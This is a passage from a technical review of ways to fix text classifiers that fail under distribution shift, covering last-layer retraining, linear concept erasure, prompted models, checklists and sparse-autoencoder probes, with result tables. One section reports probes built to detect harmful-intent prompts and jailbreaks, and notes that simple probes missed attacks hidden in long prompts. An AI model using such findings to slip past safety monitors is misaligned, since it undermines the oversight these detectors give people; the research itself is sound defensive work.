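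The loss varied widely between tasks. It was only 4 points for deciding whether a tweet is offensive, but 51 points for a pair of tasks that includes deciding whether a text attacks a specific target. Edman and colleagues suspect that differences in labelling guidelines or data collection explain the larger loss, since 51% of the texts in that dataset were labelled as targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in two similar datasets. If the guidelines differ, this is concept shift, which no edit to existing features can repair.

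Detectors of machine-written text show the same limit. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, training on several benchmarks together improved scores on a benchmark left out of training, but they remained far below scores on the benchmarks used in training.

### Retraining only the final layer

A developer with few labels can retrain only the final layer of the network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) keep the trained feature extractor and replace the final layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of texts from each group. A group is the set of texts that share a label and a value of the spurious cue. They penalize the weights to remove unhelpful features, repeat the training with ten random balanced subsets, and average the resulting weights.

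The method depends on the extractor having learned the genuine features, even if the old final layer gave them little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network on images in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. In its worst group, the network correctly classified 38.4% of ordinary test images, but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. But in an artificial task where an easy cue always agreed with a much harder one, a new final layer could not recover the harder cue well.

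The table gives their results for BERT on toxic comments and on MNLI, where words such as "never" are the spurious cue. The method in the last row concentrates training on the group with the highest error and needs group labels for the whole training set.

| Method | Toxic comments, worst group | Toxic comments, average | Sentence pairs, worst group | Sentence pairs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
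| Ordinary training | 55.6% | 92.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| New final layer | 70.1% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Training focused on the worst group | 69.9% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

A new final layer matched the more resource-intensive method on toxic comments and achieved about three quarters of that method's gain on sentence pairs. But it lowered average accuracy on toxic comments by 4.9 points, so it would not be worthwhile if the mix of incoming comments stayed the same.

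Balancing the groups requires knowing the confounder and labelling it in the small set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) tests retraining with only the classes balanced. On toxic comments, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 57.6% after retraining on unbalanced data. Balancing the groups as well added little, which suggests that much of the weakness came from the rarity of toxic comments and not from identity terms. The 80.4% is not comparable with the 70.1% above, because group-balanced retraining also scored higher in this paper. On sentence pairs, balancing the classes made no difference.

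Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve performance on the worst group, but the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

A final layer trained on labels from the new source can also reverse a spurious cue, which deletion cannot do. In the two-cue example from the theory section, training on balanced data gives the spurious cue a weight of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, which has the same effect as deleting it. If the labels instead come from a source where the cue is right only 10% of the time, its weight becomes ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20, and reversing the cue raises accuracy from 80% to 90%.

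FIND and SHIFT also retrain the final layer, but on the original, biased data. SHIFT's oracle, a probe trained on balanced data, is essentially the repair that Kirichenko and colleagues propose. On that task, SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's overall accuracy, using the researchers' interpretation of features instead of a balanced labelled set.

### Erasing a known cue

If the developer can name the cue, linear erasure can remove it from the activations without anyone reading features. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, derives the edit that changes the activations least while making the cue linearly unpredictable. Write x for an activation, μ for the average activation, Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, and σ for the covariance of each entry of x with the cue. For a cue with two values, the edited activation is

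x − σ × [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

After the edit, the cue has zero covariance with every entry of the activation, and no linear classifier can predict the cue from the activation with lower expected loss than a constant guess. Fitting the edit requires texts labelled for the cue, but it can then be applied to unlabelled texts.

The choice of texts matters a lot. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first, a, is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and the second, g, is 1 for women and −1 for men. The professions are equally common, 80% of nurses are women, and 80% of professors are men. The formula replaces the first entry with a − 0.6g and the second with zero.

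| Person | First entry before | First entry after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.6 |
| Female professor | −1 | −1.6 |
| Male professor | −1 | −0.4 |

After the edit, the average is zero for both women and men, as intended. Among nurses, however, the first entry now indicates gender. Female nurses are also closer to the boundary than male nurses, so with some noise the classifier would misclassify them more often. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines this difference between erasing a cue overall and erasing it within each task class. One alternative it discusses, SPLINCE, also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label.

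If all the nurses are women and all the professors are men, as in SHIFT's training data, the first entry becomes a − g, which is zero for everyone, so the edit erases the profession too. To avoid this, a developer needs gender-labelled texts about male nurses or female professors. A developer who could see a and g as separate features would delete g, even without such texts. This is the clearest technical advantage of editing features by hand, provided that the features are separate.

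### Replacing the classifier with a prompted model

A prompted language model needs no training labels, so it cannot learn a spurious correlation from the developer's dataset. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted and trained models on five hate speech datasets. It also tested a checklist, in which a language model answers ten yes/no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group or quotes hateful language without endorsing it. A small decision tree, trained on labelled data, then uses the answers to classify the text.

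The table gives ROC-AUC, the probability of ranking a hateful text above a harmless one. Each score, except those in the second column, is an average over the four datasets not used for training. The prompted model was not trained on any of them.

| Training dataset | BERT, same dataset | BERT, other datasets | Gemma 3 27B, prompted | Gemma 3 27B, checklist | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
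| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.778 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.796 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 | 0.665 | 0.746 | 0.846 | 0.862 |

Prompting Gemma worked better than using BERT on a dataset it wasn't trained on, but fine-tuning Gemma on a dataset other than the one it was tested on worked better still. Fine-tuning was less reliable for Mistral 24B, another open model. When fine-tuned on HateXplain, it averaged 0.658 on the other datasets, compared with 0.803 when prompted and 0.901 with the checklist.

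The checklist also puts human judgement into a classifier. As in concept bottleneck probing, people name the relevant concepts in advance instead of deleting irrelevant ones, and the method needs no labels from the new source. But it is slow. Gemma 3 27B took 2.7 seconds per text on one graphics card, so a million comments would take about a month.

When labels from the right source are available, training a model on them usually works better than prompting one. On the 15 classification tasks of Edman and colleagues, a prompted GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 58.6, while Qwen3-4B models trained separately on each dataset averaged 68.5. The prompts included no labelling guidelines, so a better prompt or a stronger model could narrow this gap. Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *Small or Large?*, found that small fine-tuned models consistently classified pathology reports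 better than a large prompted model. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites a comparison across 16 datasets in which fine-tuned BERT-type models beat prompted models on most tasks, even when the prompts included examples.

When the only available labels come from another domain, however, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends prompting a large model instead of fine-tuning on those labels, though it studies grading answers rather than classifying texts. This recommendation agrees with the BERT results in the table but not with those for fine-tuned Gemma.

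Models without task training can also be confidently wrong before any shift. On hate speech, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 45.5% of comments and was right on only 67.4% of those. When Iqbal and colleagues simulated label shift, Jev's calibration error grew by at most one percentage point more than DeBERTa's, averaged over 2,000 scenarios. An adjustment for label shift that used no labels reduced Jev's calibration error on hate speech by 1.8 points, but recalibrating with labelled texts helped much more. The simulation left the texts within each class unchanged, and prompted models can also degrade when the texts change, as the comparison across years in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* shows.

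### Probes on autoencoder features

Some of the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from the idea that a classifier using a few meaningful features would ignore spurious ones and so withstand a shift. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea, in which they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts with harmful intent, using 4,046 examples. To test the probes under shift, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) absent from training. They also included harmful-looking prompts made innocuous, for example by asking the model only to list synonyms for the key words.

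The baseline, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on held-out prompts from the original sources and 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it but were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

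Part of the problem was information that the SAE had discarded. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, without the error term, lost only 0.002 of ROC-AUC on held-out prompts but 0.048 on the new ones. An editor who can see only the SAE's features could therefore miss evidence that matters mainly after a shift.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999, which left no room for improvement, so this test could show that SAE probes were worse but not that they were better. Linear probes can still fail under other shifts. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed nearly all attacks hidden in long prompts.

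*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 datasets, using Gemma-2-9B. The researchers chose the best method for each dataset by its validation score. They picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. On eight datasets with a covariate shift, such as a translation into another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

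The researchers then tested whether spurious features caused the drop in performance. On three of the eight tasks, one language model described the probe's eight features and another, o1, which was told what the shift was, ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top feature raised ROC-AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. For the third, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so spurious features were not the main cause.

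The task of recognising the phrase "living room" shows another cause. The best feature had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The feature is relevant but unstable, so a person judging it by relevance would have kept it. The sparsity theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the features that a rule uses to behave similarly in training and in use.

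### Replies to the negative results

Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's highest value over the whole prompt. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* later tested that design on 60 datasets. The design raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learns how to weight the tokens.

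Goodfire, an interpretability company that has described using SAE probes to find personal data, objects that recent evaluations mostly used clean labels and little dataset shift. This is true of many of the 113 datasets, but the study that used them also tested deliberately mislabelled data and found no advantage for SAEs. Both studies also included shifted texts.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that SAEs may fail because of how they compute features. Both linear probes and SAEs failed on new combinations of known concepts, but sparse coding recovered the underlying variables. Sparse coding searches for the best few features for each input instead of computing them in one pass, as SAEs do.

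Marks, who co-developed SHIFT, raises a different objection: training a probe on a few SAE features tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, not whether a person can improve a classifier by removing features they have judged irrelevant. Training selects the probe's features by how well they predict the labels, so it will include a spurious feature that predicts them well. A person can remove such a feature even though it predicts the labels.

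Marks is right about the distinction, so the DeepMind result is not direct evidence that human editing fails. But the lost information and the English-only feature would affect an editor as much as a probe. Marks also says he is less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated cue because word deletion succeeded on the biographies.

Both negative studies found SAEs useful for inspecting data. Smith and colleagues noticed by reading features that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, and the correction presumably helped the linear probe as well. Correcting the data may be a better use of an SAE than editing the classifier for a developer who can retrain.

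### What each repair needs

The times in the table assume 15 seconds to label a text, 10 seconds to judge a word cloud and one minute to read an SAE feature.

| Repair | New labels | Knowledge of the confounder | Access to internals | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label fresh texts and retrain | About 100 to 5,000 or more, from the new source | None | Ability to retrain | 25 minutes to 21 hours or more |
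| Retrain the final layer | A small set, from the new source or with balanced groups | Needed to balance groups | Hidden features | Depends on the size of the set |
| Linear erasure | For the cue, on texts where it does not always match the label | Needed | Activations | Minutes if a word search can label the cue |
| Prompted model | None, except to check accuracy | None | None | Time to write and test a prompt |
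| Word deletion | None | Needed, or found from explanations | Ability to retrain | 11 minutes for three rounds on newsgroup posts |
| FIND | None | Workers must recognise irrelevant patterns | Hidden features and final layer | 50 minutes per network |
| SHIFT | None | Editor must recognise irrelevant features | Activations and an SAE | About an hour for 67 features |

Human edits are most valuable when no labelled text from the new setting exists. Before a launch, for example, the texts may not exist yet. In other cases, privacy rules may keep labellers from reading the texts, or the important class may be so rare that a random sample contains almost no examples of it.

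A developer in that position can still try a prompted model, a checklist or word deletion. Editing internal features has no good substitute only if these fail too. For that to happen, the unwanted cue must match the label throughout the available data and be impossible to reduce to a list of words. The service must also handle too many texts, or need results too quickly, for a language model to read every text. Marks thinks interpretability is mainly valuable in cases like this, where no available data separate the unwanted cue from the intended one. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that such cases would arise in practice, since developers could put the effort of interpreting a model into creating the missing data instead.

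Without labels, the developer also cannot tell whether an edit has helped. Checking takes perhaps 200 labelled texts, about as many as DeBERTa needed to outperform Jev on hate speech. A developer with these labels can also retrain the final layer on some of them and use the rest to compare retraining with the edit.
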